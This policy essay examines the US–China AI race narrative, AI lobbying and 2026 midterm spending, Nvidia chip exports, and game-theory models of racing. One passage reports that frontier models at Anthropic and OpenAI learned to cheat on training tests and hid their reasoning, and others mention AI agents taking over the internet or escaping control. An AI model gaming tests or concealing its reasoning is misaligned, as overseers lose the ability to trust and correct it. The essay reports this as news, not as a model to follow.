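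Lobbyists themselves think that invoking China sways policymakers. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone once he brings up China, Responsible Statecraft reports. In the same article, Hashim infers that experienced lobbyists keep using the argument because "it works". Hashim co-wrote *When the chips are down*, so his view is not independent support for that study. Andreessen's account is more useful, though he was describing his own success and may have overstated it.

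The argument that the United States is in an AI race with China has spread well beyond debates about AI safety. AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, found that companies and security officials cited the race to oppose antitrust action and privacy law, and to win government support for large-scale AI. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race in 2025. Its chief executive warned that a patchwork of U.S. state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead.

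Officials sometimes cite competition with China to justify a decision the government had already made. On his first day in office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had set safety requirements for developers. DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day, and Sacks said the model showed Trump was right to revoke the order. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke it on his first day.

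### The money in the 2026 midterms

Companies can also try to influence who gets elected. A super PAC is an American political committee that may spend without limit on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI policy in the November 2026 elections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, while Anthropic backed Public First, which wants stricter oversight. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published before officials had called every race.

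| Network | Spending | Candidates backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | over $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It put $27.38 million into party primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The network believed that money had more effect there, while voters were still learning the candidates' names. In June it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million to help him, but he lost.

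The industry's side did badly in competitive races. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines the AI committees' spending with that of the much richer cryptocurrency industry, and reports that the two industries' side lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won a seat in Congress with help from Public First.

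Some of the AI money spent on the midterms probably repelled voters. In NBC's exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the AI committees changed tactics before election day because of a backlash from both parties. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes much of the anger to the cost of living and the war in Iran. The Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican committee with no special interest in AI, spent more than $558 million and lost all five of its most important races.

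The election changed who holds power over the industry. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Democrats planned to use their new majority against technology companies, and that Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had given $116 million in the election cycle, mostly to Republicans.

The election results matter less for relations with China. Leading the Future opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority", but it and Public First fought over whether a single federal law should override the states' AI laws. Anthropic, Public First's best-known backer, wants tighter chip controls than Trump's. If Public First had won every race, Congress would have become stricter with AI companies and quite possibly with China as well.

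### Companies that want to sell to China

Chip designers want to sell in China. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has lobbied against tightening them. Their campaign focused on two Nvidia chips.

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below the limits in American export rules so that it could keep selling to China legally. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for it anyway. Nvidia took a charge of several billion dollars for stock it could not sell, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president, and in July the administration reversed itself. A few weeks later Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China.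 The decision infuriated many of Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the revenue going to the government. The reasoning was the commercial one that Sacks had given, and the best chips would still not be sold to China. The fee does not address the concern that the chips are dangerous in Chinese hands, but it gives the government income that it would lose by banning them again.

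Hashim, who helped write the main critique of the race narrative, is also one of the sharpest critics of these sales. His *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that losing the American lead in AI models would be damaging, increasingly so as models improve, and that chips determine who is ahead. He thinks Huang's advice may help Nvidia's market share but makes sense only if one denies what selling China the best chips would do. He accepts that there are good arguments for selling chips no better than Huawei's best, because China gains little it could not make itself. The H20 comes much closer than the H200 to meeting that standard. As Hashim's position shows, a person can think companies have exaggerated China's ambitions and still want to keep the best chips from it.

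### Nvidia in November 2026

The dispute became a scandal in the autumn. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports that he had had a relationship with a woman who, American intelligence reportedly concluded, had passed information to Beijing. Ajker Patrika's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that China denies it. According to the New York Times, as cited by 80,000 Hours, American officials believe she was recruited to gather information and possibly to press for sales of Nvidia's best chips. None of this is proved, and the billions of dollars Nvidia stood to make from those sales would be enough to explain Huang's position.

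Within days the US government restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres. *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, connects the timing to the Republicans' defeat in the midterms and the reports about Huang, which both strengthened calls in Washington to get tougher with Beijing. The measure was a large one, since the Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting it abroad. Officials had probably been working on such a rule for some time, so the scandal may have affected the rule's timing more than whether it was issued. The historian Chris Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground* that a summit between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen ended the same week without extending the Busan truce.

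After the board refused Huang's offer to return, President Trump publicly urged Nvidia to take him back. On 23 November, after consulting senior government officials, the directors voted unanimously to do so. Trump said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law and did not regard his return as a security risk (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He also told Nvidia to complete its internal investigation of whether it had complied with export controls. According to Business Today's *NVIDIA reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO after board review*, a separate inquiry into whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang continues, and the board has set up a committee on national security and export controls.

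In this case, Trump himself lobbied a company to restore the man who had lobbied him. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official for East Asia, called the outcome a huge victory for China because it showed that Trump believes in technology exports whatever others in Washington want. By contrast, a Hindustan Times columnist suspects that Trump's opponents seized on the affair to control his China policy, and warns against making strategy in a panic. He also defends the old arrangement on data centres as a deliberate trade-off, since it drew Chinese spending away from China's own chip factories and may have let Americans see what the developers were doing.

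Within two weeks, one company's troubles had helped advocates of confrontation, while its friend in the White House had helped advocates of trade. American industry's best-placed lobbyist was pushing for trade, which is hard to reconcile with the view that industry as a whole is driving the tech war.

### Would Washington have turned on China anyway?

Much of the hostility towards China predates the AI lobby. Trump's first administration restricted Huawei and pressed the Dutch government over lithography machines before ChatGPT existed. In 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology companies to work with the military, so in that case the government was recruiting industry. Americans' opinion of China worsened during the trade war and the pandemic. Even Graylin, a critic of the race narrative, accepts that it grew out of genuine security concerns.

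Politicians of both parties talk about competing with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the idea that a country can win a race by regulating less, quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, saying at a hearing that America has to beat China in AI. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said at the same hearing that she wanted to win too. Biden made American leadership over China a theme of his farewell address. These remarks came after years of lobbying, so we can't tell from them what the speakers would have thought without it.

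Shortly before Biden left office, the news site Axios reported what his senior officials had told reporters on background. Amadori and colleagues recount that the officials worried about ethics, misinformation and job losses, but said they weighed every move by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. These remarks are better evidence of what the officials believed than speeches would be, because people who were only repeating an industry's talking points would have had little need to do so when they weren't going to be quoted by name.

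The lobbying also suggests that industry steered an existing fear of China and did not have to create it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that people can get anything done in Washington by attaching the word China to it. That can be true only if the people in power already fear China. Industry was most successful on regulation, where lawmakers could act on that fear by not passing new rules. On chips, where acting on it meant forbidding American companies to sell, industry split and the restrictions have swung back and forth.

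Industry influence still matters because a lawmaker who has heard for eight years that every AI rule helps China will find it hard to judge one on its merits. People in other countries hear this argument too. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

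Industry also accuses China of meddling in American debates. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at a panel with two Chinese scientists. Doug Kelly, chief executive of the American Edge Project, said that China was running a coordinated propaganda campaign to turn Americans against data centres, and that Sanders was falling for it. Foreign governments do run influence campaigns, and Beijing would gain if the United States built fewer data centres. But Kelly's group gets money from Meta, one of the largest builders of data centres, and people who live near them have many complaints of their own. Whether or not it is true, the accusation is useful to industry because it makes calls for regulation sound disloyal.

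### Who gains from self-reliance in China?

Chinese companies cannot finance parties or take part in election campaigns, and China has no public register of lobbying, so outsiders know far less about who influences whom there than in the United States. The companies' interests are easier to identify. Huawei designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. Both benefit when Washington bans sales of an Nvidia chip to China or when Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying one. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment profit from Beijing's rule on buying domestic equipment.

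After the Trump administration allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to resume, the Chinese government summoned the company over alleged security risks in the chip, which Nvidia denied. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) published an analysis predicting that China would ban the chip from government and defence purchasing and push harder for a fully Chinese supply chain, from software to silicon. It also noted that the summons gave Beijing leverage in its talks with Washington. Protecting Huawei and bargaining with Trump were both reasons to summon Nvidia, so the episode doesn't show which mattered more to Chinese officials.

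Ministries and local governments also have stakes. Officials who have put public money into chip factories would have to explain the losses if Nvidia took those factories' customers. Cities that hand out free computing power want to attract AI companies, whoever made the chips. The Ministry of Commerce deals with exporters, who suffer when Washington retaliates. One of its researchers, Zhou Mi, told Bloomberg that China's response to the new American rule would depend on how it affected Chinese enterprises. Xi also has reasons to keep relations calm, since he expects a fourth term from a party congress in 2027 and is still purging senior officials.

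Chinese AI developers and Huawei have opposing interests in access to American chips. The developers need the best hardware they can get, and many have trained their models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, spending money that might otherwise have gone to Chinese chipmakers. The American rule of November 2026 cuts off much of that supply. It will hurt companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, and may well lead customers who had been avoiding Huawei to buy its chips.

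## Why do AI developers keep racing each other?

American AI companies would compete to build the best model even if China had no AI industry. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI sell similar products to the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money with almost nothing to restrain them. The potential market is also very large, and Anthropic put its own at $30 trillion before its stock market listing.

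Testing a model takes time, and many of the harms from a faulty one would fall on people who neither built nor bought it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, treats this as an ordinary market failure, like pollution. A company that doesn't pay for all the damage its product might do will spend too little on preventing it.

### A simple model of the race

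*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) models this trade-off with game theory. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

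The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, and 1 minus its enmity if a rival does. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.4. If the leader takes every precaution and wins, the follower gets 0.6. But the follower could finish first by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.8, which is worth almost 0.8 to it, so it does. The leader then has to drop some precautions to get back in front, the follower lowers its safety level a little more, and both keep going.

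Developers stop racing when overtaking is no longer worth it. If the leader's safety level is s, its lead is Δ and the enmity is e, the follower must lower its own safety level to just below s − Δ to overtake. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The two amounts are equal when s = Δ ÷ e, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula.

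With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity doubles to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. A leader can take every precaution if its lead is at least as large as the enmity, while two equally capable teams take none if there is any enmity between them.

These percentages are not forecasts, because real companies choose their precautions repeatedly, several can succeed at once, and most accidents would not ruin everyone. But the formula shows that a developer can be cautious only in proportion to its lead over its nearest rival, and that the same lead allows less caution the more the competitors dread each other's success.

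### Does it help to know how rivals are doing?

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about rivals can raise the danger. The table gives the average chance of disaster, calculated with their formulas, for teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
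| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing about where the competitors stand has to weigh the small extra chance of winning it gets by cutting corners against the risk of spoiling a win it might have had anyway. Once everyone can see that the race is close, both front-runners have a strong reason to cut corners. Adding teams makes close races more common, so it usually raises the danger.

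Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. In their model, two profit-seeking companies can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and if either company's AI gets too far ahead of that research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A company that can see its rival's progress can slow down for as long as the rival does, and speed up if the rival does. If companies hide their strongest models for a while, one can speed up and build a large lead before the other notices.

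The two papers' results differ because teams in the older model choose only once and cannot respond to each other. AI companies respond to each other all the time, so the newer model is the better guide to secrecy between them.

The model is not reassuring, though, because the companies race for ever when the risk is low. In the simplest version, where the risk stays constant, two equally advanced companies earn more if both race than if both slow down, unless the yearly risk of disaster is greater than the extra yearly profit growth from racing. If racing added ten percentage points to growth, companies that cared only about profit would accept a 9% chance each year of a disaster that ended both companies. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would slow down more readily if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

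There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them a step and a half and paid more immediately, but increased their risk of a setback at the end. The researchers expected people to be more careful when that risk could reach 90% than when it was capped at 60%, but found no difference.

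They also found that an unsafe move by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by more than 80%. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. These results need repeating, because the analysis was unplanned and playing a short game is different from running a company. But they fit the idea that developers respond more to each other than to the danger itself.

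### How the race keeps itself going

Developers have to stay near the front to raise the money they need to train new models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, the blogger Scott Alexander guessed in November 2025 that training GPT-6 would cost OpenAI $25 billion to $75 billion. Young companies raise much of this money from investors, who want to own part of a leading company. xAI raised $20 billion in a single round. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down.

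New releases quickly make older models look dated. They pushed Kimi K3 from third place to ninth in about two months. A company that spent those two months on extra testing might have fallen as far and lost customers.

Pausing also sets a company back further than it used to, because AI now helps to build its successors. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this use of AI is the main reason AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026. A company that pauses falls behind in both its products and the tools it uses to make the next ones.

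Some people join the race even though they fear it. OpenAI's charter expresses concern about a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that would put safety first, but they believed that leading on safety meant building models at the cutting edge, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023). Their company became another strong competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

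People who work on safety at these companies hear that if they stop, someone worse will get there first. In Amodei's version, refusing to build AI would hand it to authoritarian powers. The argument is hard to answer from inside one company, since any developer can make it about another. It also lets worried researchers keep working at a speed they consider dangerous.

By the autumn of 2026 many of these researchers were no longer reassured. On 24 November the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen people who knew of the internal discussions, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their strongest unreleased models were safe to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the models had learned to cheat on the tests that developers use to train them, and increasingly hid their reasoning. Some staff wanted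 training to stop, others thought the problems were fixable, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety. These anonymous accounts don't show how many employees agree, and worried people are more likely to talk to reporters. But neither company dismissed the concerns, and both said that safety could slow their releases.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted some delays. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic put off training a recent model to strengthen its security. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI said on 18 November that it had paused some training runs and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra until it met the company's safety standards. So the race does not force companies to release each model as soon as it is ready, and in Armstrong's terms their safety level is well above zero.

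Staff at both companies have also discussed keeping future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from misuse of the models but might make the race worse. The companies could keep using their best AI to build better AI, and competitors would know less about how far ahead the companies were. Fudenberg and Koh expect restraint to break down when competitors lack this information. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

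### Can a race make companies safer?

Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, and calls this a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In a recent example, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly said his company would do the same.

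This works best for the leading company, and Amodei admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, and especially because a company in second place can also set an example. They disagree mostly about how good the best current safety practices are. If those practices are nearly good enough, spreading them quickly may justify some acceleration.

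### Does a lead buy time for safety?

The best-known defence of racing is that the leader has time to be careful. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the United States should build a healthy lead over China and be ready to use part of it to work on safety at the most dangerous stage. He thought this would be impossible if China were only a month or two behind. The Armstrong model partly supports him, because a larger lead results in more caution in that model.

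Qian quotes Amodei's claim that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed down more. Amodei therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". He would use the time it provides to study today's models, which he calls a gold mine of insight into how AI goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

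The rule doesn't allow Amodei a full year, because American companies are only about six to nine months ahead of China. He expects tighter controls on chips and copying to widen that lead over the next three to five years, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). But he also fears that a group of misbehaving AI agents could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Most of the extra lead would come after the danger he most wants to prepare for, which is one reason his plan also calls for an agreement with China.

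A national lead also gives a company with a close American rival little room to slow down. If Anthropic is six months ahead of China but only weeks ahead of OpenAI, it can slow down by only a few weeks before OpenAI overtakes it. American companies could use the national lead only by slowing down together. Amodei accepts this and proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.

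Others object that nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. Qian put this question to people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead before slowing down, and none had a clear answer. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since one country could have the better model while the other had more AI in its factories and weapons. He also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If losing control is the main danger, a government that won the race could still lose control of its AI.

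Pursuing a lead may also use up the extra time that the lead is supposed to provide. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* complains that Amodei asks the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead. Chip controls might do both, because they slow China without speeding up American companies. But Qian notes that people who want a wider gap also want to push American AI forward, including by having AI improve itself, which is the kind of progress Amodei most wants to restrain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that racing makes the other side more likely to race too.

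Developers can take some precautions without having a lead over their rivals. Alexander estimated that the safety laws under discussion in late 2025, which mainly required large developers to test their models and publish their safety policies, would add about 1% to the cost of training. Stricter rules might add another 1%. On his figures, an American company that could train a model ten times larger than China's best could still train one about 9.8 times larger. This is a strong argument against the claim that the United States can't afford safety rules because of China. It doesn't settle whether to slow down, which would lose developers months rather than money.

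### When a company's lead becomes the country's

Developers need things from the state that money alone can't buy, such as permits, land and grid connections for data centres, and protection from foreign rivals. They can cite national rivalry when they ask for these. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House in 2025 about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues note that in August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of steps that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

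The government has granted many of these requests. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for data centres and make federal land available for them. Two months earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said this was necessary to avoid losing to China, but the measure did not become law.

Government agencies have also taken up the companies' complaints about Chinese competitors. Seth's *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were distilling American models to close the gap, and urged Washington to tighten export controls. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American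 models. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

A government that sees its companies' lead as its own is reluctant to let them give it up. When Amodei called for a slowdown that September, Trump denounced such efforts as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China get ahead. Both men wanted to keep China behind, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* observes, but Amodei wanted to give up some of the lead for safety, while Trump wanted to keep it.

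National rivalry also raises the stakes. A company that loses to a competitor loses customers, but Amodei says that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States and the world, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if China took the lead "nothing else would matter". People who believe this have much higher enmity, in Armstrong's sense, than two companies competing for subscribers. In the worked example, doubling enmity halved the leader's safety level even though its lead stayed the same.

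The state is also the only body that could stop the race among American companies. Competition law limits what rivals can agree to, and Amodei says that some of the coordination he wants will need government support. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, issued in the autumn of 2026, encouraged companies to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that the largest developers agree on a level of capability beyond which they would need extra safeguards to continue, but there is no binding agreement. If Congress imposed such a limit on every American developer, none would have to fear that another would overtake it during a pause, though they would still have to worry about China, which American law can't bind.

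## How can believing in a race start one?

An American developer that wants to slow down has to consider what China would do, and China's choice depends partly on what its leaders think the Americans are doing. Two governments can each prefer a slower pace and still hurry because each expects the other to hurry. Believing in a race could therefore start one, even if the race was at first a fiction, as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh believes.

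In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) gave this pattern its name. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In his example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton thought wars could start the same way. If two nations are convinced that war between them is inevitable, each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, weapons pile up, and the expectation helps to bring on the war.

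Such beliefs are hard to correct, because people who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof. Someone who had predicted a Chinese dash for AGI would also feel vindicated if Beijing began one in reply to an American dash. Merton also mentioned the reverse, a "suicidal prophecy" that changes what people do and so fails to come true. A warning that China is about to overtake the United States might spur Washington to stay ahead, and the warning would then look alarmist. The outcome is therefore a poor test of whether a warning was sound.

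### When would a state rather hold back?

In the 1970s Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, analysed the security dilemma, in which one state's defences alarm another. The RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the problem is worst when nobody can tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones. The two are hard to tell apart in AI, because a model that finds security flaws for a company to repair can also find them for an attacker.

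In Jervis's spiral model, both states are mainly afraid, so threats make the rivalry worse and reassurance helps. In his deterrence model, one state is aggressive, so reassurance encourages it and firmness restrains it. A policy that keeps the peace in one case can therefore lead to war in the other.

In what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, a state races even if it is certain that its rival is holding back. It also races if its rival does, so both race, though both would be better off if neither did. In a trust dilemma, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race.

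Abraham and colleagues built a model in which either game can arise. Two countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that skimps on precautions. One of them will reach AGI first and gain more than the other. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either accelerates, both face a greater danger of accidents, misuse and conflict.

Suppose that first place is worth 100 and second place 40, and that a country accelerating alone has a 70% chance of coming first. These invented numbers show how the shared loss changes the game. The table gives one country's average result.

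| What the two countries do | Shared cost of 5 | Shared cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep a normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| It accelerates alone | 77 | 62 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

If the shared cost is 5, each country gains by accelerating whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is 20, a country that accelerates alone ends up worse off, so neither has a reason to start. But if one does start, the other does better by following, with a payoff of 50 instead of 38. A country loses 8 if it accelerates when its rival doesn't, and 12 if it holds back when its rival accelerates. It therefore accelerates once it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do so, since 8/(8 + 12) is 40%.

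The model assumes that the two countries agree about the risk of accidents. But if one thinks the risk is small, it accelerates, and the other has to follow even if it is very worried. Leaders' beliefs about accidents therefore matter as much as their beliefs about each other.

According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a state that was sure its rival would hold back from building superintelligence would also hold back if it thought the chance of catastrophe was high enough. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, that chance would have to exceed 10%. If it would be only as bad as winning would be good, the chance would have to exceed 50%. One commenter objected that leaders who hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death might consider winning as good as catastrophe is bad.

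How bad it would be to lose doesn't affect that dividing line, but the worse losing would be, the less suspicion a state can tolerate before it builds. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and catastrophe is still nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a state in this model builds once it thinks the rival is more than 56% likely to build. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold falls to 29%. So the claim that the loser will lose everything can lead both states to build, even though both would still prefer that neither did.

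Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons not to. If superintelligence could overpower every army, a state that lost control of it would be helpless, its rivals might attack to stop the project, and the few people in charge of it could overpower their own government. States that care most about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds it. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two numbers, which contradicts their text.) With these payoffs, a state should race only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival is racing.

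They also show how fear can lead a state to build something it dreads. Suppose Washington thinks its own superintelligence project has a 10% chance of escaping control, but that China is 20% likely to build one if Washington stops. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If it came to believe that the chance of a Chinese project was 5%, it would stop by the same reasoning.

Several other researchers think self-interest could favour restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that it could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, and Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that shared risks accumulating along the way could make cooperation possible. But nobody can measure the payoffs. The level of suspicion a state can tolerate ranges from 29% to 89% in these examples, depending on how bad a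 race is compared with coming second. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic largely because they assume that mutual restraint is worth ten times as much as a mutual race.

### How a warning can tip both sides

A scare is easier to follow step by step in a smaller game. Here "arming" means any crash programme, such as a rush to put AI into weapons or to build AGI first. A state that arms loses 3 points whatever its rival does, and gains 1 point if the rival holds back. A state that holds back while its rival arms loses 9 points.

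| One state's result | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 0 | −9 |
| It arms | −2 | −3 |

Arming needlessly leaves a state worse off by 2, while failing to arm when its rival does leaves it worse off by 6 than if it had armed. A state therefore arms when it thinks the chance of its rival arming is above 2 ÷ (2 + 6), or 25%.

Suppose each state thinks there is a 10% chance that the other will arm. The average loss is then 0.9 from holding back and 2.1 from arming, so both hold back. Now suppose a warning raises one state's estimate to 40%. Its average loss would be 3.6 from holding back and 2.4 from arming, so it arms, although it still thinks its rival probably won't. The rival had no plans to arm, but it sees the first state arming and would lose 9 by holding back, so it arms too. Each state loses 3 protecting itself against a threat that did not exist before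 the warning.

Someone who expects AI to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage would put the loss from being left behind much higher than 9. If the loss were 41, a 5% suspicion would be enough to make a state arm, so almost any warning could lead it to do so.

*The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) uses a game of this kind to explain how a third party can start a conflict that neither state wanted. Each of two leaders knows their own cost of acting aggressively but not the other's. Hawks always act aggressively, doves never do, and moderates do so only when they are afraid. Some fear spreads even without a third party. A moderate who is almost a hawk acts aggressively in case the other leader is a hawk, a slightly calmer moderate does so in case the other is almost a hawk, and so on.

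Baliga and Sjöström then add an extremist in one country who wants its leader to be aggressive, knows that leader's preferences and can make a public statement. It can lead both countries to arm, even though everyone knows what the extremist wants and the statement contains no evidence about the other country. The extremist has no reason to speak if the leader at home is a hawk, who will arm regardless, or a firm dove, who never will, because the statement would only make the other country more dangerous. When the extremist does speak, the foreign leader therefore infers that the leader at home is a moderate who will arm out of fear. The foreign leader then arms, unless he is a firm dove, and the leader at home arms because he expects this.

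The extremist also does harm by staying silent, because silence is a sign that the leader at home is not a waverer who would have stayed peaceful if left alone. The foreign leader therefore becomes warier than if the extremist did not exist. On average, leaders on both sides end up worse off, including the most aggressive ones.

The two leaders can't easily agree to ignore the provocation. Each wants the other to hold back even if he doesn't plan to do so himself, so a promise to stay calm is weak evidence that he will. Leaders also lose support at home when they look weak. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly because of the Iranian hostage crisis. If looking tough makes a leader popular enough, the calm outcome is no longer possible.

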